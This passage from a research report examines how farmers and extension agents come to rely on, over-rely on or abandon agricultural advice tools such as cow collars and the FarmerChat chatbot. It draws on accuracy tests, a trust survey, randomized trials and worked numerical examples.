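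In Ag Proud in 2024, Julio Giordano described two trials by his group at Cornell University that tested what happens when staff do act on alerts. Both covered the first three weeks after calving, when illness is common. In the first, staff examined 625 cows every day from the third to the tenth day after calving, and another 624 mainly when a collar or a fall in milk yield triggered an alert. They diagnosed illness in 17% of the first group and 14% of the second. The alert-led group needed far fewer examinations, and the groups did not differ significantly in milk yield or in how many cows the farm culled by 150 days. But 15–20% of the sick cows in the alert-led group never triggered an alert, and staff found them only by watching the herd.

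The second trial compared alerts with watching alone. Dairy Herd Management's *The Cost of Missing Sick Fresh Cows* gives the results from the Cornell team's economic analysis:

| | Alerts | Watching alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cows examined | 61% | 24% |
| Cows diagnosed with an illness | 37% | 22% |
| Milk per cow in the first three weeks | 523 kg | 495 kg |
| Cows sold or dead by 100 days | 12% | 17% |

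Staff examined 24 of every 100 cows in the alert group without finding an illness, compared with 2 of every 100 in the other group. Still, the alert group earned about $11 more per cow after the costs of monitoring and treatment. The trial's protocol required staff to examine cows on alert. A farm that bought the same collars but, like the Kentucky farms, checked only one alert in five might see little of that gain.

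## What is known about reliance on farm chatbots

A farm chatbot gives advice only when someone asks, unlike a cow collar, which sends alerts without being asked. An operator who loses faith in the chatbot can stop using it, while one who trusts it completely may spray whatever it recommends, as Wu did. Much of the research on farm chatbots concerns FarmerChat, which the non-profit Digital Green offers in Africa and India. Researchers have described how it works and how much its users like it, but they have not published figures on how often farmers follow its wrong answers or on whether an early wrong answer drives them away.

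### From a spoken question to an answer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a service handles a typical question. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones and asks in Swahili when to plant. One program turns her speech into text and another translates it into English. The system identifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, so it requests a forecast. It then looks up planting advice in its documents, and a language model writes an answer from both. A program translates the answer into Swahili, and a synthetic voice reads it to her 5 to 8 seconds after she asked.

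The lookup step is called retrieval. According to *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024), FarmerChat draws on sources vetted by experts, including training manuals, research papers, lists of banned chemicals and transcripts of farming videos. Software cuts these into short passages and represents each one as a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. It represents the question in the same way, then gives the best-matching passages to the language model.

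Each step can go wrong. In an example from Collis and colleagues, a Hindi speaker said the word for "mushroom", but the software transcribed it as a similar word and translated that as "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong thing. Leading translation programs also translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy as "money". A farmer who asked about mushrooms would probably notice an answer about mosquitoes, but she might not notice if the system confused two diseases of the same crop, as FarmerChat did in 2024 with late blight and bacterial blight of coffee.

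The documents may also lack the answer. In 2024 FarmerChat left about a quarter of questions unanswered, and two-thirds of those were on topics its documents did not cover. An unanswered question may disappoint a new user, but she knows that she has no advice. A document that is outdated or written for another region is more dangerous. Rice growers in Bihar, India, and in western Kenya face different pests and may use different pesticides. A model can summarise an old leaflet accurately and still give wrong advice, and an automatic check against the documents would not detect the error.

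Vague questions cause another kind of error. One FarmerChat user typed only "Coffee spraying", which could be a question about what to spray, when, how much or against which pest. An agronomist would ask which, but a language model may pick one meaning and answer it confidently. The developers of an Indian voice assistant therefore instructed it to ask counter-questions and check the context, according to IFPRI's *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (2026). (IFPRI is the International Food Policy Research Institute.)

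New users may be especially likely to ask unclear questions and so get poor answers. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues had a language model rate the clarity of more than 20,000 questions. It rated 53% of those from the most active 5% of users as clear, while the most common rating for everyone else's questions was "somewhat clear". Questions also became clearer over time. This may be because users improved with practice, but it may also be because people whose vague early questions got useless answers stopped asking.

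Small error rates add up over several steps. Suppose a chatbot transcribes a farmer's question, translates it, retrieves information, writes an answer and translates the answer back. If each step works 98% of the time and a failure at any step spoils the answer, only about 90% (0.98⁵) of the answers are sound. A test of the language model alone would miss most of the errors.

### How accurate the answers are

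The best current models do well on written questions about growing crops. *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026), from the University of Illinois Center for Digital Agriculture, announced a public test of them in January 2026. According to the test's own site, AI AgriBench, several of the models and farm services tested scored above 95% for accuracy, and more than half scored above 90%. The test's developers expect questions that involve photographs, or decisions that require data and reasoning, to be harder.

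Models have done much worse on farmers' own questions in Bengali. *KrishokChat* (2026) tested six models on 350 of these questions without letting them look anything up. A small model, Gemma 4, made things up in 23% of cases, and a version of Gemini 2.5 did so in 38%. Retrieval and newer models would probably lower these rates. Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate, 1.7%, but its answers had almost no words in common with the reference answers. A chatbot can avoid false statements by giving hardly any usable advice, so a low error rate does not show that its answers are useful.

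Missing information was also the larger problem when Digital Green tested several models on questions from Bihar. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' answers with facts that agronomists had verified. GPT-4o Mini, now an old model, gave only 26% of the facts in the experts' answers, and extra training on such facts raised this to 50%. Outright contradictions were rare. On 200 pesticide questions, the researchers counted about six from ordinary models and three from models with the extra training, too few to show a reliable difference. At most two involved a dose wrong by more than a factor of two. But leaving out a fact, such as how long to wait between spraying and harvest, can be just as harmful as stating a false one, and harder for the farmer to notice.

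Advice can also be correct in general but wrong for the person asking. In *Understanding Farmer Information Ecosystems in Kenya*, Ng’ang’a, Grossi and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI-generated advice did not fully meet the needs of small-scale farmers in four counties, particularly on gender and local culture.

Farmers can check a doubtful answer more easily if they know its source. GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, an undated comparison on a weed-management website, describes how four weed scientists tested chatbots. ExtensionBot, which was built for farm advice, consistently linked to its sources, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek rarely gave any. But ExtensionBot earned only 54% of the possible points, so linking to sources doesn't guarantee a good answer.

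None of these tests graded the answers FarmerChat sent to farmers in 2025 or 2026, so its error rate in the field is unknown. Farmers can also give up on an accurate chatbot. Kpodo points out that hidden language options and confusing menus can reduce farmers' trust, and accuracy tests do not detect these problems.

### What 99% trust means

In July and August 2025 the research company 60 Decibels phoned 450 Kenyan farmers who had used FarmerChat. Its *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* reports that 99% considered the chatbot's recommendations trustworthy. According to the full results in its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), interviewers asked 421 of the farmers how trustworthy or untrustworthy they considered the recommendations, and 82% answered "very trustworthy" and 17% "somewhat trustworthy". 60 Decibels did the study for Digital Green, which supplied the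 list of contacts. 60 Decibels calls Digital Green its partner and does not state who paid for the study.

The figure does not measure over-reliance, which would require knowing which answers were wrong and what the farmers did with them. Nearly everyone might trust a chatbot because it is nearly always right, or because they cannot tell when it is wrong.

60 Decibels tried to find out what farmers had done with FarmerChat's advice. Digital Green supplied each farmer's last three questions and the chatbot's answers. Interviewers could see only the questions. They reminded the farmer of them and asked what she had done as a result. Analysts then compared her account with the answer. Two-thirds of farmers reported an action or decision. Of the 282 accounts the analysts compared, 39% matched the advice completely, 41% partly and 20% not at all. Overall, 49% of the 450 farmers had done something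 that at least partly matched the advice.

Whether farmers followed the advice is much better evidence of reliance than a trust rating, but nobody graded the answers, so the survey cannot measure over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that farmers followed. Suppose that each of the 450 farmers received one answer, that 50 of these answers were wrong, and that 220 farmers did as they were advised. Over-reliance would be zero if all 220 had received right answers, and 100% if the 220 included everyone who had received a wrong one.

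Farmers can also credit the chatbot with advice it did not give. One farmer asked how many meals a day a dairy cow needs. FarmerChat recommended two or three balanced meals and suggested Napier grass. The farmer reported raising the cow's feed from 50 to 70 kilograms a day and adding young maize plants, after which her milk rose from 18 to 22 litres. The farmer credited FarmerChat, though its recorded answer mentions neither change.

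Only 8 of the 450 farmers mentioned inaccurate information when asked about problems with the app. If FarmerChat got 5% of answers wrong and a typical user had asked ten questions, about 40% of users would have received at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Either FarmerChat is far more accurate than that, or most users who received wrong answers did not notice the errors or did not mention them. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learn the right answer have little reason to lower their trust.

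IFPRI and Digital Green are running user tests in India and Kenya that could help explain where trust in farm chatbots comes from. Researchers watch farmers and extension agents use FarmerChat in the field, hold group discussions, examine usage logs and check the answers for accuracy. The official results are not yet out, but preliminary observations in Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* suggest that trust rises when advice agrees with farmers' experience and with what other advisers have told them.

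Checking a chatbot's advice against experience is sensible, but a farmer who follows the advice only when it matches her own opinion can never learn from it that she is wrong, and she will accept any mistake she already shares. A better check is to try the advice on a small part of the land and share it with others only after seeing it work, as some FarmerChat users did, according to Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues. Such a trial can lead to appropriate reliance when the advice has quick, visible effects, but it helps less when the advice changes the yield by a few percent.

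### Users who had already left

Surveys of a tool's current users tend to miss the people it disappointed. In January 2024 Digital Green held group discussions with 199 Kenyans who were asking FarmerChat at least two questions a week, which excluded anyone who had quit after a bad first answer. In a follow-up interview, one lead farmer said that "the answers are 100% correct". Yet when Digital Green evaluated FarmerChat that year, about a tenth of its answers scored poorly for faithfulness to its documents. The system ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time, so these scores are weak evidence of its accuracy now, but they show that an enthusiastic user's opinion can be far from the measured performance.

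60 Decibels sampled more broadly, from a list of 7,131 people who had used FarmerChat at least once since January 2025, which could include people who had tried it once and given up. The list omitted anyone who had quit before 2025, though FarmerChat had started in Kenya in October 2023. Only 19% of the people selected took part, and those who had lost interest were probably less willing to spend 40 minutes talking about the app. About half of the respondents had a university or similar education, so they may have been better at judging the answers than most Kenyan farmers.

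If people who had quit FarmerChat were less likely to agree to an interview, the survey could have missed a good deal of distrust. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a third of the people on the list had quit, and that 7% of them agreed to an interview, compared with 25% of the others. The overall response rate would be 19%, as it was in the survey, but quitters would make up only 12% of the interviews. If half the quitters distrusted FarmerChat and nobody else did, the true level of distrust would be 17%, but the survey would find 6%. The actual survey found about 1%. Under these assumptions about distrust, quitters would have to be almost entirely absent from the interviews to produce a figure that low. Some respondents may also have reported trust out of politeness to the interviewer, or because they had not noticed errors in the advice.

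User counts have the same weakness. Digital Green reported more than 15,000 FarmerChat users in 2024, and its communications director later told Rural 21 that over a million farmers use it. Neither figure shows how many people tried it and left. In 2024, 35% of users asked nearly 80% of the questions, so most users asked fairly few.

The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* reports that many American producers still prefer a human expert even when an automated tool gives accurate recommendations. Surveys of chatbot users also leave out farmers who never try one, so they cannot detect this under-reliance.

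The way a tool presents its advice can also matter more than its errors. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a trial in which farmers could view sensor readings from their fields on a dashboard for 15 days, then received advice based on such readings through a WhatsApp chatbot for another 15. They largely stopped looking at the dashboard by the second week but used the chatbot almost daily. Fifteen days is too short to show whether they would have kept using the chatbot for a season.

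### Three trials without results so far

Researchers have registered three large randomized trials of farm chatbots, which avoid some of these problems because they also follow farmers who lose interest:

| | Kenya | Ethiopia | Northern Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 600 villages | 317 kebeles (the smallest administrative units) | 240 villages |
| Comparison | FarmerChat, a video, both or neither | Agents trained, agents trained and asked to sign up farmers, or neither | Four ways of explaining risk, all with a chatbot |
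| Main outcomes | Use of advice, knowledge, good practices, decision-making | Use of FarmerChat, knowledge, confidence, practices, productivity | Fertilizer use, trust and satisfaction, yield and profit |
| End date | March 2027 | January 2028 | December 2027 |
| Published results | None | None | None |

The Kenyan trial, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate 2025), began in Nakuru County in September 2025. It has four groups of 150 villages each. In the FarmerChat groups, staff help farmers install the app and advise them on how to phrase questions. The video features a local farmer and is meant to raise viewers' ambitions and encourage new ideas. In April 2026 the researchers added two treatments in the 300 villages with FarmerChat, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials. A hundred villages get extra sessions to sign up more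 farmers, and another hundred get meetings where users share their experiences and give feedback to Digital Green.

This design can show whether FarmerChat helps farmers on average, but not how often they follow wrong advice, because the researchers compare farmers with and without the app, not farmers with good and bad answers. A count of good practices would also not capture a farmer spraying the wrong chemical on FarmerChat's advice. The shared-experience meetings could provide some evidence about farmers who abandon the app. If farmers who had stopped asking questions start again after hearing about their neighbours' results, the meetings may have made up for the learning they missed after quitting.

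*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, covers about 2,600 farming households and 317 extension agents in the Oromia region. It tests whether training the agents is enough or whether they also need encouragement to sign farmers up. The researchers expect to detect a change of about 21% in farm revenue. If wrong advice cost one farmer in ten half her revenue, average revenue would fall by only 5%. The trial would probably miss a drop that small, and gains from right advice could offset it. This trial, too, does not compare farmers whose first answers were right with those whose first answers were wrong.

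The Nigerian trial in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) comes closest to addressing how farmers react to disappointment. It assigned 420 maize-growing households to each of four groups. One group's chatbot recommends fertilizer and gives single figures for the expected returns. The other three groups have a chatbot that also explains how yields and prices may vary. One of these three also watches a short video about risk, and another plays a game in which farmers invest in fertilizer, see what they earn, and are encouraged to ask the chatbot about the odds.

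Trust is a main outcome, so the researchers could test whether farmers who have heard about the risks lose less trust after a poor harvest. But a poor harvest does not show that the advice was wrong, and every group has a chatbot, so the trial cannot show what farmers would do without one. If luck partly decides players' earnings in the game, the researchers could also compare later chatbot use between farmers who lost money and those who did well. Losses in a game can affect how farmers use a real service, as they did among the Karnataka coffee growers, but they are only a substitute for a chatbot's first mistake.

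### How to measure the effect of a bad first answer

A chatbot's logs already contain much of the data researchers would need to study how early failures affect later reliance. Researchers could take the first answer each new user received and have agronomists grade it without knowing whether the farmer kept using the chatbot. They could then compare how much farmers with good and bad first answers used the chatbot later, and how often they accepted wrong advice.

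Agronomists grading the answers should start from the farmer's original recording, because an answer about mosquitoes looks fine to someone who reads only the mistranslated question. They should mark harmful omissions as well as false statements. Digital Green's reviewers agreed on more than 90% of judgments about doses and other quantities, but less often about practices that depend on local conditions. A second grader should therefore assess advice about those practices, and a third should settle disagreements.

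The main comparison should use each farmer's first answer. A study limited to farmers who had received five answers would exclude those who quit after one or two, who are the most important to include. Suppose 10% of first answers are wrong, and 50% of farmers who receive a wrong answer stop asking within two months, compared with 40% of the others. The study would need about 2,100 farmers for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Digital Green's experts had reviewed more than 25,000 questions and answers by early 2026, so grading 2,100 is feasible.

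Later acceptance of wrong advice is harder to measure. If researchers looked only at farmers who were still using the chatbot, a bad start might seem to make people more trusting, simply because the sceptics had left. They should therefore phone everyone after two months, including those who quit, and test them all on the same farming problems. Each farmer would say what she would do, hear an answer from the chatbot, and decide again. Some of the answers would be wrong, and the interviewer would correct them before the call ended. Invented figures show how the results would distinguish the possible responses to a bad first answer:

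| | Good first answer | Bad: gives up | Bad: carries on as before | Bad: learns when to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still asking after two months | 60% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Follows right advice in the test | 70% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows wrong advice in the test | 60% | 35% | 60% | 30% |

Hypothetical problems cannot fully replace real decisions, so researchers could also grade later answers within a day and phone farmers who had received a wrong one. They would ask what the farmer planned to do and then correct the advice immediately, because it would be unethical to let her spray the wrong chemical as a test. Each correction would also teach her something about the chatbot, so only the first call to each farmer would measure reliance unaffected by earlier corrections.

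Researchers would need to ask farmers whether they noticed that the first answer was wrong. A 10-point rise in quitting could mean that a bad answer makes every farmer slightly more likely to quit, or that only a fifth of farmers noticed the error and became 50 points more likely to quit. In the second case, making errors easier to notice would cause many more farmers to quit unless the chatbot also made fewer errors.

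Farmers who get bad first answers may also differ from other farmers, since they may ask vaguer questions or grow crops that the chatbot's documents cover poorly. Corrections to the documents would allow a fairer comparison. If Digital Green replaced an outdated leaflet on potato blight on June 1, new users who asked about blight in late May would have received the old advice, and those who asked in early June would have received the new advice. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, and researchers could compare them without deliberately giving any farmer a wrong answer.

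## How extension agents and other advisers affect reliance

Christina Matsenga had no smartphone to consult when her goat stopped eating. A farmer support agent in her part of Malawi photographed the goat, sent the pictures to the chatbot Ulangizi, and read its answer aloud in Chichewa, according to Devex's *The AI apps helping the world's low-income farmers work smarter*. Without the agent, Matsenga would normally have had to travel 25 miles to see a government extension officer. Many other farmers may also first get AI advice through someone they already know. Fewer than 3% of rural Malawian households report using digital advice services, and most farmers still rely on sources such as radio and government extension, according to IFPRI's *Enhancing farm productivity and rural livelihoods through ICT interventions in Malawi*.

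An agent can do more than carry messages. She can filter out wrong advice, adapt the rest to the farmer's field, explain failures afterwards and pool results from many farms. She also lends the tool her reputation, whether or not she means to. These activities should affect abandonment and over-reliance in different ways:

| What the intermediary does | Abandonment | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
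| Filters advice | Falls, because fewer errors arrive | Falls, unless farmers stop checking for themselves |
| Adapts advice to the field | Falls | Falls, if she knows the field better than the tool does |
| Explains failures | Falls | Rises if she makes excuses for the tool |
| Pools results | Falls | Falls, but slowly |
| Lends her reputation | Falls at first | Rises |

### Checking a draft before the farmer sees it

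*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Ghanaian system in which a language model drafts advice on pests and an extension officer approves or edits it. At training workshops, officers reviewed 135 drafts. They approved 102 unchanged, reworded 14 without altering the advice, and made substantive corrections to 19 (14%). Sixteen of these corrections concerned which pesticide to use or how much, the kind of mistake that killed Wu's sesame.

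Li and colleagues count a draft as correct if an officer approved it, so they cannot tell how many errors the officers missed. If 27 of the drafts had been wrong and the officers had corrected 19 of them, the other 8 would have been counted as correct. The system also stores approved answers and reuses them for similar questions, as it did for 60% of 1,240 simulated queries. An error that one officer misses could therefore reach many farmers.

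Even imperfect screening by an extension officer makes early failures rarer. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, and the officer removes 14 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 4 of the right ones. The farmer receives 76 right pieces and 6 wrong ones, so the chance that her first piece is wrong falls from 20% to about 7%.

The effect on over-reliance depends on how the farmer responds to knowing that an officer has checked the advice. Without the check, she might have followed 10 of the 20 wrong pieces of advice. If the officer removes 14 of them and she follows everything that remains, her over-reliance rises from 50% to 100%, but she follows only 6 wrong pieces. If the officer had removed only 8, she would have followed 12. A farmer who used to follow a share v of the wrong advice and now follows everything will follow less wrong advice than before only if the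 officer catches more than 1 − v of the errors.

Some of the Ghanaian officers' corrections kept the advice and added the brand names of pesticides sold locally, the dose for a knapsack sprayer, and the best times of day to look for pests. A farmer who has to guess the dose may get a poor result and blame the chatbot. According to IFPRI's *Asking the right questions*, extension workers probe what a farmer means. An agent can therefore also clarify a question as vague as "coffee spraying" before typing it in.

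Filtering or adapting a tool's advice helps only when the intermediary is more reliable than the tool on the question involved. In the East African test with cassava photographs, the app did better than the extension officers, so an officer who always overruled it would have made the advice worse.

Agents may also turn to a chatbot when they are least able to check its answers. Kenyan extension agents told Singh and colleagues that farmers often asked them about things beyond their expertise. In Malawi, the support agents are lead farmers trained by the non-profit Opportunity International. Before they had the Ulangizi chatbot, they took difficult questions to government extension officers, sometimes in person. Ulangizi cut transport costs for 76% of its users, according to Opportunity International's *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but when it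 saves an agent a trip, the question no longer reaches an expert.

### Two hundred farms and ten outcomes

Farmer support agents in Malawi generally serve 150 to 200 farmers each, as Gondwe (2025) reports in *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate*. If 200 farmers follow a tool's advice, their agent could see 200 outcomes in a season, while each farmer sees one. But the farms share weather and pests, so advice that fails on one is more likely to fail on another. Statisticians express this overlap as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. The number of independent outcomes that n overlapping ones are worth is

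n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If outcomes on different farms have a correlation of 0.1, the agent's 200 outcomes provide about as much information as 10 independent ones, since 200/(1 + 199 × 0.1) is about 10. A correlation this small is easy to overlook because, for a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, a failure on one farm raises the chance of failure on another only from 20% to 28%.

| Farms | Correlation 0.02 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
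|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| 200 | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 2,450 | 49 | 10 | 3 |

The bottom row is the number of households per government extension worker in the Malawian districts studied by BenYishay and Mobarak, whose experiment is described below. At a correlation of 0.1, an adviser gets at most 10 independent outcomes a season, however many farms they advise. A Kenyan lead farmer, who supports 15 to 30 others, would get 6 to 8, and could learn almost as much as an officer responsible for thousands.

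Ten outcomes give a much better estimate of a tool's accuracy than one, but the estimate is still rough. If a tool is right 80% of the time, the success rate the agent observes in one season will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. The agent would need 33 independent outcomes to distinguish that tool from one that is right 60% of the time, which would take four seasons at this rate if the seasons themselves are unrelated. The correlation between outcomes also depends on the tool. It is close to 1 for a seasonal forecast that covers the whole district, and may be close to 0 for a chatbot that answers questions about many crops, unless its answers rely on the same outdated leaflet or mistranslated word.

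Pooling farmers' results works better when the adviser can compare those who followed the advice with those who did not. A farmer testing a planting method on her own plots needed 17 years to make the 34 comparisons that would reliably reveal an 8% loss. An agent with 34 farmers using the method and 34 not using it could make 34 comparisons in one season, and the effects of a drought that hit both groups would largely cancel out. The agent would still have to allow for the fact that better farmers may be more willing to try new methods.

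To judge a tool's accuracy, an extension agent also has to hear about its failures. Suppose a tool succeeds on 140 of 200 farms, or 70%. If all 140 satisfied farmers tell the agent their results but half of the other 60 stay away from her meetings, she will hear of 140 successes and 30 failures and estimate its accuracy at 82%. If disappointed farmers are instead more likely than satisfied ones to report their results, she will underestimate it.

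### Explaining a failure and vouching for the tool

After the maize farmer's seedlings die in the dry fortnight, an agent might tell her that the forecast covered the whole district and that it did rain 20 kilometres away. The agent might also dig up a seedling and find that cutworms had eaten the roots. Accurate explanations like these keep farmers from giving up a good tool for the wrong reason, and can teach them which advice to doubt.

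An agent who promoted the tool also has a motive to blame the seed, the soil or the farmer when the tool fails. Excusing even a few failures can do a lot of damage. In the Beta model, overlooking one failure in ten was enough to keep the farmer using a tool that is right only half the time. The nearest thing to a farm test of explanation is the recorded calls to Karnataka coffee growers, which softened reactions to errors but also led growers to answer fewer forecasts. A visit from an agent might work better than a recorded call because the agent can examine a dead plant.

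When an extension agent vouches for a tool, the farmer expects more of it before she has used it. Suppose she gives the endorsement the same weight as six successes, so that she starts at Beta(9, 1) instead of Beta(3, 1) and expects the tool to be right 90% of the time. Two early failures then lower her estimate only to 75%, and she would quit only after seven failures in a row. But if the tool is right half the time and its successes and failures are evenly mixed, she needs more than 70 outcomes to give it up, compared with more than 16 without the endorsement. Giving the endorsement that much weight would be reasonable if the agent had seen the tool used on many farms, but not if the agent had only attended a training day.

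Chatbot developers depend on this borrowed trust. Every type of Kenyan interviewee in Singh and colleagues' study valued FarmerChat's offer of expert-endorsed information. *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (High, Singh and Nemes, 2025), a case study of FarmerChat in four countries, found that the chatbot made advice more accessible and personal but still leaned towards one-way communication. The study concluded that FarmerChat's full potential depends on embedding it in social structures that farmers already trust. Ulangizi borrows trust from the Malawian government as well as from local agents, since it uses the agriculture ministry's manuals and follows its official advice.

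The person who lends a reputation can lose it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested how people judge a human adviser who makes a mistake that AI then corrects. Their 157 participants played students planning a semester's courses with an academic adviser. For about half of them, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the group, the adviser found the mistake alone in a rule book, an AI tool that the adviser had called up found it, or an AI tool that monitored the conversation flagged it automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the adviser again:

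| AI involvement | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Adviser calls up the AI | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

A single corrected mistake significantly reduced trust in the adviser and willingness to return to them. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake. The drop in trust in the adviser looks smallest with automatic monitoring, but the difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant, and with 22 to 29 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The AI was never wrong and gave participants little evidence to judge it by.

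These results suggest that a field agent who lets a farmer watch a chatbot correct her may lose standing with him, which gives her a reason not to check her own advice in front of farmers. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when an adviser catches the AI's mistake, or when she passes one on without noticing. A farmer like Matsenga, who hears the chatbot's advice from the agent, might well blame the agent for the mistake.

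### Whom farmers believe

A large experiment in Malawi shows that the people farmers trust most are not always those who persuade them. In *Social Learning and Communication*, BenYishay and Mobarak (2014) studied how farmers in 168 villages took up either pit planting (sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture) or Chinese composting (turning crop residues into fertilizer), depending on the district. In some villages, a government extension officer promoted the practice. In others, the officer trained either one lead farmer, who was usually better educated and had more land, or five "peer farmers" whom the village considered ordinary. A further 48 villages received no promotion.

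Villagers rated lead farmers as more trustworthy and more skilled than peer farmers. But 43% thought the average peer farmer had a farm about the size of their own, compared with 34% for lead farmers.

The researchers offered half of the communicators a reward if enough of their neighbours learned about the practice in the first year and adopted it in the second. An officer could earn a bicycle, a lead farmer a large bag of fertilizer, and each peer farmer a package of legume seed. The rewards cost about $80 per village in total. Peer farmers who weren't offered a reward hardly learned the practice themselves and had almost no effect on anyone else, but those who were offered one persuaded more people than officers or lead farmers did.

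J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary of the same experiment from a research network that promotes randomized trials, gives somewhat different figures from the 2014 paper. Both report how many percentage points higher adoption was than in the villages without promotion:

| Communicator with a reward | Pit planting, 2014 paper | Pit planting, J-PAL | Composting, 2014 paper | Composting, J-PAL |
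|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension officer | 5.5 | 0 | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| Lead farmer | 6.3 | 7 | 14.4 | 27.5 |
| Five peer farmers | 10.2 | 14 | 26.1 | 39.1 |

Peer farmers rank first in every column. Part of their advantage could be that there were five of them, but they also did better than lead farmers, by 23 percentage points, where the number of communicators per household was similar. The most persuasive were those whose land and use of inputs most resembled their neighbours'. This makes sense if farmers want to know how a practice will work on a farm like theirs, which an officer cannot learn from training.

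BenYishay and Mobarak measured adoption of practices that raised yields, so following the communicator was usually the right decision. The experiment does not show whether farmers would have rejected bad advice from a peer farmer. A peer's similarity to other farmers is a good reason to believe him about how a method performed on his land, but not about which weedkiller is safe on sesame.

A local person can also help farmers act on advice they have already received. *Information delivery in times of crisis* (Goeb, Maredia and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Myanmar after the military coup, when trust in outside information was low. Some maize farmers received text messages about controlling the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize, and others received the messages with support from a lead farmer. Both groups learned more about the pest. There was suggestive evidence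 that farmers with lead-farmer support controlled damage more effectively with pesticides than those who received only messages, and that they spent more on pesticides and hired labour than farmers who received neither.

### Advisers who earn more when farmers say yes

Communicators in Malawi earned rewards when other people adopted the practice, much like a sales commission. Farmers did not seem to hold this against them. They rated peer farmers with rewards as more honest and knowledgeable than those without, and lead farmers' ratings were no lower with rewards. Some farmers may not have known about the rewards, but they could see that the peer farmers were working harder. According to J-PAL, 81% of rewarded peer farmers held at least one demonstration or training session, compared with 39% of those without rewards.

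The same rewards would have spread a bad practice just as readily. Paying agents for each new chatbot user has the same weakness, because an agent earns as much for recruiting someone who believes every answer as for someone who checks. Targets can create similar pressure without money. In the Ethiopian trial of FarmerChat, agents in 106 kebeles receive encouragement to sign farmers up, according to the AEA RCT Registry. These agents have a reason to recommend FarmerChat before they know how well it works in their area.

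Input dealers have a more direct conflict of interest, because they sell the products they recommend. In many developing countries, they are a major source of both pesticides and information about plant health, according to Alokit, Muzira and colleagues. A dishonest or merely hopeful dealer would not block errors evenly. Imagine that a chatbot gives his customers 50 recommendations to spray and 50 not to, and that 10 of each are wrong. The dealer passes on every recommendation to spray. He looks hard at the others, corrects 5 of the 10 that are wrong, and talks farmers out of 10 of the 40 that are right:

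| | Chatbot alone | Through the dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Sprayed without need | 10 | 20 |
| Left unsprayed when pests were coming | 10 | 5 |
| Total errors | 20 | 25 |

The advice has become worse, but customers will probably think it has improved, because pests now destroy unsprayed fields half as often and needless spraying is hard to notice. A dealer's filter can therefore reduce abandonment and increase over-reliance by replacing visible errors with hidden ones.

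Not all dealers want to sell as much pesticide as possible. Alokit and colleagues asked 557 Ugandan dealers to choose among versions of a voluntary certification scheme, under which they would give advice based on integrated pest management, which uses pesticides only when other methods are not enough. The dealers valued the scheme significantly, especially for the training it might provide. However, their survey choices did not commit them to anything, and certified dealers would still earn their living from what they sell.

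*Can AI help agricultural sales reps earn farmers' trust?* (Holmes, 2026) describes Caspario, a French start-up whose platform gives distributors' sales representatives recommendations tailored to each farm. The company aims to strengthen representatives' relationships with farmers, not to replace the representatives. The recommendations could help a representative match products to fields, but they could also make a sales pitch more convincing to a farmer who cannot tell whether buying nothing was among the options the AI evaluated.

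### Advisers choosing tools that others will depend on

Even an adviser with nothing to sell does not suffer from wrong advice the way the farmer does, but the adviser does spend time entering data and waiting for an answer. Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech and colleagues studied how more than 2,000 Certified Crop Advisers, who advise North American farmers on matters such as fertilizer, pests and irrigation, weigh these considerations. The advisers compared AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial detail, the data they required and who owned those data. This kind of choice experiment lets researchers work out, for example, how much accuracy people will give up for a lower price.

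Advisers consistently preferred tools that were easy to use, even when they were less advanced, according to the University of Vermont's *Farm advisors trust their gut over algorithms now*. They chose systems that used satellite data and needed little typing over more accurate ones that required extensive on-farm measurements. Cost and control over data also mattered a great deal. Advisers who were optimistic about AI were more willing to supply the data it needed, while those worried about misuse of farmers' data remained sceptical.

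Nigerian extension agents had similarly mixed priorities when Oyinbo, Chamberlin and Maertens (2019) offered them hypothetical tools for recommending fertilizer to individual farms. Most were willing to use one and preferred a simple interface and quick results, but some cared more about accuracy and detail, and others about convenience.

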